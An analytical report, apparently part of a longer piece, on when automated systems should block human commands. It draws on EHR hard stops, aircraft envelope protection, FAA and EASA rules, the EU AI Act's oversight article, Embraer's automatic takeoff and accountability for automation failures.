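Later reviews mostly support the view that strong blocks change what clinicians do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale University review of 32 articles on hard stops in electronic health records. The review defined a hard stop as a block that either prevents an action entirely or requires another person to lift it. A soft stop lets clinicians continue once they enter a reason. Most of the studies found improvements with hard stops.

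Four studies compared hard and soft stops, and in three of them the hard stop worked better. The fourth, about reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, found no difference. But none of the 32 articles compared how often patients were harmed under each kind of stop. The Penn trial made that comparison urgent, because a block can stop orders more effectively without making patients safer.

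Hard stops can also fail because people find ways around them. Of ten studies in the Yale review that covered users' experiences, three found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a form for chemotherapy notes because of its hard stops, and the form did not improve record-keeping. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold for the block. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment as fast as they could, even when this produced contradictory records.

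False entries make a block worse than no block, because they also corrupt the information that other people and safety checks depend on. An airline pilot can't falsify an angle-of-attack vane's reading in this way. PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) summarises advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely. In the Yale review, researchers who found better acceptance attributed it to involving users, redesigning repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints.

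There is more evidence on milder alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. Most of these alerts interrupted the clinician's work. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found improvements less often (eight of 13, or 62%) than the other studies did (50 of 56, or 89%). Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

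Other recent work is less encouraging. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review of attempts to discourage tests and treatments that do patients little good, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, a randomised trial in primary care, found no benefit, although the alert's designers had worked with doctors who approved of it during a pilot. Doctors made little use of its features once it was in general use.

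*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), finds moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with built-in medication alerts reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they reduce injuries from drugs. It also lists harms such as alert fatigue and excessive dependence on alerts. But the studies of benefits and the studies of harms were done in different hospitals with different systems, so AHRQ could not say how large the net benefit is. The Penn trial is unusual because it measured some of both the benefits and the harms.

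### How often are overrides right?

Prescribing, unlike aviation, has thousands of recorded overrides that reviewers can judge afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, 2020) gathered 23 studies of them. Clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, most often on the grounds that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

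The *A* in the earlier inequality is the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. An override is worth allowing if *M*/*B*, the harm of a missed mistake relative to the harm of a blocked good order, is below the break-even ratio, *A*/(1 − *A*). The last column gives this ratio for the lowest and highest shares that Poly found.

| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides | Override pays if M/B is below |
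|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% | 1.7 or more |
| Dose | 44–89% | 0.8 to 7.9 |
| Kidney function | 27–88% | 0.4 to 7 |
| Older patients | 14–57% | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% | 0 to 19 |

For allergy alerts, clinicians were usually right to override, so a hard stop would make sense only if a missed allergy did much more harm than a withheld drug. That could be the case for a patient with a history of life-threatening reactions, but not for one who once had a mild rash. For drug interactions, reviewers in one place found no overrides appropriate and reviewers in another found nearly all of them appropriate, so the average is almost useless to a hospital. A hospital would need to examine its own overrides, one drug pair at a time, before turning a warning into a hard stop.

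These shares also depend on how easy it is to override. Some clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit, so the recorded overrides include both considered decisions and reflexes. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the doctors surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, though 76% found alerts helpful. When the hospital removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had little effect on it.

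Making overrides harder should reduce reflexive ones, so that a larger share are considered decisions. It can also deter people who have good reasons to override, as it may have done at Penn. The best level of difficulty therefore discourages wrong overrides much more than right ones, and a designer can find it only by checking both. The override rate alone isn't enough, because a low rate could mean that the alerts are good or that clinicians have given up on overriding them.

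### What the expert knows that the machine doesn't

An override is useful mainly when the operator has information that the machine lacks. In the photograph and wildfire experiments, people had hardly any such information. The wildfire players, for instance, had the same view of the fire as the AI. If some tiles had contained houses that only the player could see, the best ε would probably have been much larger, because the AI would often have excluded the tile that mattered most.

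Straitouri and colleagues give examples of what people may know in real work that a machine may not. A doctor has talked to the patient, a sports scout has watched a player, and a fire officer knows which crews are available. A pilot who sees a ridge ahead is in the same position. Experiments in which person and machine have the same information therefore probably make restrictions look better than they would be in those settings.

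Designers can sometimes give the machine the missing information instead of relying on an override. AHRQ reports that the share of alerts that were relevant varied tenfold between systems, and was higher when the software used data about the individual patient. A block that had data on a patient's diagnosis and other treatments might have allowed some of Penn's exceptions. With each fact that designers add, the machine blocks fewer justified commands, which raises *q* and strengthens the case for a hard limit on the commands it still blocks.

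This works for recorded facts that the software can interpret reliably. It works less well for a conversation, a smell of smoke or a pattern that an expert recognises but can't describe. It also fails when the machine's information is false, as it was on Lufthansa 1829.

Expertise alone does not justify an override. An expert who has the same information as the machine but uses it less consistently may do better with fewer choices. The photograph and wildfire studies suggest that this holds for ordinary people, but neither tested specialists.

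### Whether the error can be reversed

In the invented example, a missed mistake and a blocked necessary command were equally harmful. In practice, one is often easier to correct than the other, and that difference can matter more than how often each occurs.

Suppose the operator can usually recover from a wrongly blocked command, so that the expected loss from each one is 0.05 aircraft instead of 0.5. Even if half of all over-limit commands are necessary, the total expected loss is now only 0.45 aircraft with the hard limit, compared with 0.84 with the soft limit and 2.5 with no limit. Suppose instead that the operator can recover from mistaken commands, so that the expected loss from each of those is 0.05, while the loss from a blocked necessary command is still 0.5. With *q* at 0.9, the hard limit goes from the best choice to the worst, with a total expected loss of 0.70, compared with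 0.45 for no limit and 0.28 for the soft limit.

A stall at 100 feet is nearly always irreversible, but so is a missed flare. At cruising altitude, a pilot has time to recover from either kind of error, although the crew of Air France 447 had time and did not recover. A limit that suits one altitude may therefore not suit another, even during a single flight.

In prescribing, a wrongly blocked order is usually easier to correct than a serious bleed, because the doctor can place the order again. This favours a strong block, if someone notices when the block is wrong. At Penn, clinicians had a procedure for lifting the block, yet some patients waited up to three days. A hospital could reduce the risk of such delays by having a pharmacist follow up every blocked order within the hour. There is no time to follow up a blocked flare, so an aircraft's designers have to get the rule right in advance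 or give the pilot an override that works in about a second.

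## Final authority and responsibility

Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the operation of the aircraft. The same section lets the pilot break the operating rules in an emergency, a power that the King Air crew relied on over Colorado. Yet the US government also certifies airliners whose computers can block the pilot's commands.

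Section 91.3 is compatible with software limits on the pilot's commands if it is a rule about people. On that reading, no controller, airline manager or passenger can overrule the pilot, but the pilot still has to work within the aircraft's capabilities. An engine's maximum thrust, for example, doesn't violate the pilot's authority. A software limit is somewhat different because it can prevent the pilot from using lift that the wing could still produce. When that happens, the pilot remains "directly responsible" for the flight even though the aircraft did not carry out the pilot's command.

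### What the FAA requires of a limit

The FAA's ordinary rules for airliners assume that a pilot can stall the aircraft. When a manufacturer proposes something those rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for that model, meant to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) for the Embraer E190-E2, a regional jet, concern an angle-of-attack limit that "cannot be overridden by the flightcrew". They do not ask Embraer to add an override. They require the limit to work:

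- The pilot must not be able to stall the aircraft by manoeuvring it.
- The limit must also protect the aircraft from stalling in windshear and gusts at low speed.
- It must allow for ice, which makes the wing stall at a smaller angle.
- It must still be available with the abnormal flap and slat positions that are likely after a failure.

If Embraer can show all this, it doesn't need a separate stall warning for normal flight. It does need one for when the limit fails, unless it can show that such a failure is extremely improbable. A light on the display is not enough. The warning must come early enough for a pilot to avoid a stall even if they start to recover one second after it in a turn, or three seconds after it in icing. The crew of Air France 447 did not recover when their stall warning sounded, so relying on a warning as the fallback depends on pilots responding much better than that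 crew did.

Other conditions govern how a limit takes effect and what it must not interfere with. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) proposed that each protection on the Airbus A350-900 must begin in a way that is "smooth, appropriate to the phase of flight and type of maneuver", and must not conflict with the pilot's ability to change the aircraft's path, speed or attitude as needed. For an Embraer business jet, the FAA proposed that the high-speed limiter must not keep pilots from reaching normal speeds in routine flight.

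The FAA's conditions for the Airbus A321neo XLR stated that alpha floor, the automatic thrust protection, must not interfere with normal manoeuvring. Boeing asked the FAA to add emergency manoeuvring, but the FAA declined because its general conditions for that aircraft already covered all the protections in both normal and emergency operations.

Regulators therefore try to prevent the two rules from conflicting. If a limit stops only manoeuvres that no pilot needs, the pilot loses nothing by being unable to override it. In terms of the earlier inequality, certification aims to make *p*, the share of blocked attempts that are justified, as close to zero as possible.

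Automation that can override the pilot works only as well as the testing behind it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A* covers the E190-E2 and E195-E2. Simulations, analysis and an event in service showed that vertical gusts of a particular strength and frequency could set off the stall warning and engage the angle-of-attack limiter. Gusts had caused the same problem at Bilbao and on the Gulfstream G500. The FAA responded by changing the limitations in the flight manual, so pilots had to adapt to the limiter's weakness.

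### Light aircraft that the pilot cannot lose control of

In July 2025 the FAA went further for light aircraft. Its Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) rule creates a category for aircraft with simplified flight controls, and the part covering aircraft certification took effect in July 2026. To qualify, an aircraft must let the pilot control its path without directly moving the control surfaces or setting the power, prevent loss of control whatever the pilot does, and give the pilot a way to end the flight quickly and safely.

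The third requirement gives the pilot a kind of override that no airliner has. The pilot cannot take back control of the elevators but can decide to end the flight. This makes sense for sport pilots, who need far less training than airline pilots and, under the new rule, may fly only helicopters with simplified controls. Someone who had never flown a helicopter manually would probably die if a switch gave them full manual control.

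So the FAA accepts a hard limit partly as a substitute for pilot skill. This argument is much weaker for an airline captain, who has the skill and may need it when the limits disengage.

### European levels of authority

EASA has a scale that comes closer than most to describing authority. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems by what they do and by how much authority the human user keeps:

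| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user as a safeguard | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | Not applicable |

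In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards cover AI levels 1 and 2, but not systems over which people would have little or no authority, which EASA has left for later.

The table does not cover the A320's stall protection, because the levels apply to systems that learn from data and engineers wrote the protection's rules by hand. Oddly, a machine-learning tool that only suggests a diversion airport has to satisfy a framework built around human authority, while a conventional program that blocks the captain's command does not. EASA checks the conventional program too, but under conditions much like the FAA's, which cover whether the limit works and whether it hinders the pilot.

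### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
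- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The fourth item, read literally, would rule out most hard limits. If a learned system predicted a stall and capped the pilot's command, the cap would be its output, and the pilot would need a way to reverse it. The fifth is hard to apply in flight because an aircraft in the air has no safe state in which to halt. If the software is stopped, the pilot has to fly without it. The words "appropriate and proportionate" give regulators discretion to deal with both problems, but the article doesn't specify how.

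Article 14 applies to airliners only indirectly. The Act amends EU aviation law to make the European Commission take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA's consultation is part of that work. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people, so most of today's envelope protection would fall outside it even if aviation were not treated separately.

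Article 14 resembles "meaningful human control", an idea that came out of debates on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that can be traced to a person. They argue that a design undermines such control if it stops human decisions from taking effect, such as by letting an algorithm overrule human adjustments. Envelope protection overrules pilots in this way. But they also cite a definition under which people have control when they can make informed choices in adequate time. At Bilbao the pilots had about five seconds and no idea what was happening, so under that definition they would have lacked meaningful control even with an override switch.

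### Embraer's automatic takeoff

Airline pilots have always raised the nose for takeoff by hand. Embraer has built a system that does it for them, and in late 2026 this led to a dispute about authority. *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) describes the special conditions that the FAA proposed on 27 October for the system on the E195-E2. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American pilots' union, objected on 27 November. On 30 November Embraer announced that ANAC, Brazil's regulator, had certified the system.

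The sequence is short:

1. On the runway, the pilots select the automatic takeoff mode and engage the autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *Embraer Introduces Automatic Takeoffs For E2 Family*.
2. They push the thrust levers forward to the takeoff position, which starts the system.
3. They keep the aircraft on the centreline with the pedals, and the system helps by moving the rudder.
4. At the rotation speed, the system raises the nose. It then controls pitch and bank in the initial climb.
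5. At 200 feet the ordinary autopilot takes over.

Embraer's case for automatic takeoff rests mainly on consistency. Takeoff calculations must leave a margin for pilots who rotate a little early, late or steeply. Software that rotates the same way every time needs less margin, so the aircraft can leave a short runway with more fuel or passengers. Embraer claims an extra 350 nautical miles of range from London City Airport. ABC Action News' *Automatic takeoffs are coming for passenger jets* quotes the Embraer engineer Patrice London as saying, "The system is better than the pilots." Embraer also expects fewer tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and less work for the crew, especially if an engine fails.

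Under the FAA's proposed conditions, variations in the system could lengthen a takeoff with both engines working by no more than 1%. On a 1,500-metre takeoff, that is 15 metres, which an aircraft at 140 knots covers in a fifth of a second. If an engine failed, the takeoff would still have to fit within the distance in the flight manual. ANAC had adopted a special condition on the same subject in September and left open the possibility of applying it to other aircraft, according to *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026).

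ALPA's objections concern what happens when something goes wrong. In a letter quoted by Ryan (2026), in *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, ALPA's Christopher Sidor argued that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" at a moment that may demand quick, skilled action. The union asked for four things:

- a way for pilots to override the system immediately;
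- alerts that crews can both see and hear if it malfunctions;
- proof that the aircraft meets the takeoff requirements under manual as well as automatic control;
- data showing that a safety problem exists and that the system reduces it.

ALPA also doubts that the system would handle windshear or an engine failure better than pilots do, according to Haße (2026) in *US-Piloten fordern gründliche Prüfung von Embraer-Auto-Take-Off* ("US pilots demand thorough review of Embraer's auto-takeoff").

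### Does the system already have an override?

Pilots can probably override Embraer's automatic take-off system. *Enhanced take-off system* (De Tarso Ferreira, Kestenbach and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted to Embraer, describes a design that holds the pilots' controls in position, as an autopilot does, and disengages if a pilot moves any of them in any direction. If the system fails, the crew get a sound, a change on the main display and a written message, while a separate flight director keeps showing them where to steer. Embraer's engineers said in 2024 that pilots would keep their hands on the yoke, and the company told FlightGlobal that a pilot could take over "safely and smoothly" after a failure, which it considers very improbable.

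The certified aircraft may not work like the example in the patent. If it does, the pilot can override the system in a fraction of a second by pulling, which comes naturally. This is a far better override than any available to the crews at Bilbao or on Lufthansa 1829.

On that point, ALPA is mostly asking the FAA to require something that Embraer already seems to provide. A requirement would still matter because it would also apply to later versions of the software. U.S. rules already require an autopilot quick disconnect on both pilots' control wheels, and that requirement may cover automatic takeoff if the FAA treats it as an autopilot function. Pilots who override the system would regain only their usual authority, still subject to the E195-E2's angle-of-attack limiter.

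A pilot who takes over must also have an aircraft that is easy to fly. In the patent, the system deliberately sets the tailplane out of trim so that the nose rises faster. This produces a force on the controls that a pilot taking over during rotation would feel without having caused it. The crew of Ethiopian 302 had a far worse version of this problem. The FAA's proposal addresses this risk by requiring Embraer to show that the aircraft has no unsafe characteristics, including when out of trim.

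ALPA's request for proof under manual control is harder for Embraer to meet. Suppose the system fails to raise the nose and gives no alert, and the pilots take two seconds to notice and pull. At 140 knots, the aircraft uses another 144 metres of runway in that time, almost a tenth of a 1,500-metre takeoff. The margin for slow pilots would have covered some of this distance, but the system's benefit comes partly from reducing that margin so the aircraft can carry more fuel and passengers. If Embraer had to meet every requirement with a pilot flying by hand, it would lose much of that benefit. The FAA should ask how often the system fails without an alert, because a very low rate would justify the smaller margin.

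The union is also right that Embraer's evidence is mostly about performance. A more consistent takeoff may well be safer, but an airline that uses the consistency to carry more weight gives up some of that safety. Both sides have interests beyond safety, since Embraer wants to sell aircraft and ALPA's members fly them for a living. The FAA has not decided, and Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff* notes that Brazilian certification does not authorise the system in the United States. Embraer's announcement gave no date for airline service.

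### Acting without consent

ALPA assumes that a trained human is the best safeguard when events move fast. But in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan reject the principle that the human must always have final authority. They argue that when a person has too little time to understand a warning and act on it, a machine should sometimes take authority without that person's approval.

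A machine that has detected a danger can warn the person, ask for permission to act, or act on its own. The first two work only if the person notices, understands, agrees and responds in time. If that takes four seconds and the accident is two seconds away, a machine that has to wait for consent provides no protection.

A simplified version with invented figures shows where the argument stops working. Let *c* be the probability that the danger is real when the machine detects one, and *k* the probability that the person approves the machine's action in time. Assume that the person always refuses an action that isn't needed. With *M* again the harm of a missed danger and *B* the harm of a wrong intervention, acting without consent is better when

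c × (1 − k) × M > (1 − c) × B

Suppose the two harms are equal and the machine is right 80% of the time. If the person has one second and would approve in time in only 10% of cases, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.2, so the machine should act. If the person has ten seconds and would approve in 90% of cases, the left side falls to 0.08, so the machine should ask.

Inagaki had earlier applied this thinking to takeoff. If an engine fails, pilots must decide whether to stop or continue, and above a speed called V1, they should no longer try to stop. A failure just below V1 can leave a pilot less than a second to decide. Inagaki concluded that whether the pilot or the machine should have authority depends on the speed at which the engine fails.

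The FAA's design standard makes a similar exception to its override rule when the user has too little time to decide. The F-16's ground-avoidance system fits the argument well because an unconscious pilot can't consent.

The weak point is *c*, because the machine's estimate of the danger determines whether it may act alone. An error in that estimate therefore also removes the human check that might have caught it. MCAS acted without the pilots' consent because a false reading indicated danger. The argument therefore supports letting the machine act alone only where designers have good independent evidence that it is nearly always right, and where the operator can take back control once there is time to think.

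### A pilot who means harm

An operator can also be hostile, unlike the mistaken, startled or unconscious operators in the cases so far. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain tried to get back in but could not. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and all 150 people aboard died. The BEA concluded that the copilot had planned the crash.

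A limit that no pilot can override restricts a malicious pilot as much as a careless one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Embraer EMB-550 cover a load limit that the pilot cannot exceed, either inadvertently or intentionally. But the A320's hard limits made no difference on Flight 9525, because the aircraft never came near them. It flew into the ground under control, at a permitted speed and angle of attack. In 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Airlines Flight 470 had also used the autopilot to fly an airliner into the ground, killing 33 people.

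A limit that could have stopped either pilot would have to prevent the aircraft from flying into terrain, and neither pilot could have a way to switch it off. Flight 1549 shows the danger of such a limit. Its captain deliberately descended towards the surface, far from any runway, with the ground-proximity alarm sounding. A system that treated this as an attack and pulled up would have stalled the aircraft or prevented the captain from choosing where to land. Designers could add an exception for a double engine failure, but they would then need others for a fire on board, an error in the terrain map, and emergencies that nobody has thought of.

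Removing every override also leaves the crew with no remedy when the automation is wrong. The captain of Lufthansa 1829 regained normal control because the crew could switch off an air data unit. Because those switches work the same way for any pilot, a malicious one could use them to turn off the angle-of-attack limit.

The cockpit door is a limit of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted doors that people in the cabin could not force. In case the pilots were unconscious, crew outside could enter an emergency code, but someone in the cockpit could block it. The designers gave final authority to the person in the cockpit because they expected the attacker to be in the cabin. On Flight 9525, the door worked as designed and kept the captain out.

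One compromise is to require two people to agree. After the crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, though it later let airlines decide. A switch that two people had to operate from opposite sides of the cockpit would make it harder for one pilot to disable a protection, but a pilot whose colleague had collapsed could not use it. Another idea is to let people on the ground lift or impose a limit. The Lufthansa technicians identified the frozen vanes from the ground, but they needed most of an hour, and a radio link that can take control of an airliner is a target for attackers.

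Each danger should be weighted by how often it occurs. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are extremely rare, with only a handful of accepted cases in several decades. False activations and sensor faults are also rare, but this report has described more than ten. That favours keeping a crew override and trying to prevent deliberate crashes through medical care and cockpit staffing.

### The moral crumple zone

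If a machine can refuse a command, someone still has to answer for the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for failures in highly automated systems tends to fall on the wrong person. She writes that the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

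Section 91.3 could encourage this, since it makes the pilot "directly responsible" whatever the software did. The rule pairs that responsibility with final authority, but a hard limit removes some of the authority without reducing the responsibility.

Air France 447 is one of Elish's main examples, but the official inquiry only partly supports the idea. The BEA's account of the accident starts with blocked probes, then mostly describes the crew's errors. The BEA traced many of those errors to the pilots' training and the cockpit's displays, and asked regulators to improve both. International rules also require the BEA, like other accident investigators, to aim at preventing accidents rather than apportioning blame.

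The crew had authority because the angle-of-attack limit was no longer active, but they lacked an accurate picture of the situation. Elish's idea fits this case better if "control" includes knowing what the machine is doing as well as having the power to overrule it.

Bilbao is a fairer test of the theory, because the pilots had neither the authority nor the information. If the theory always held, the inquiry should have blamed them, but CIAIAC named the cause as the activation of the angle-of-attack protection, in a combination of gusts and stick movements that the designers had not considered. The G500 directive supports the theory, because it put the pilots' inputs ahead of the gusts that induced them. These cases suggest that the crumple zone is a real risk that a careful inquiry can avoid.

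The usual reply to Elish is that designers and operators are also held responsible for accidents. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge over MCAS. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate the families of dead passengers up to a set amount even if nobody was at fault. Courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. A new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

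But one party can pay compensation while another takes the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been looking at a phone, and could have braked in time by watching the road. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, and US investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as the operator. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against it. Only the operator was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment, and got three years' probation.

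To divide responsibility fairly, an inquiry needs to know what the operator commanded and how the machine responded. In the Bilbao and Hudson accidents, the flight recorders stored both the pilots' stick movements and the aircraft's response, so investigators could show that the pilots had commanded more nose-up pitch than the aircraft delivered. Without the stick data, it would have looked as if both crews had failed to flare.
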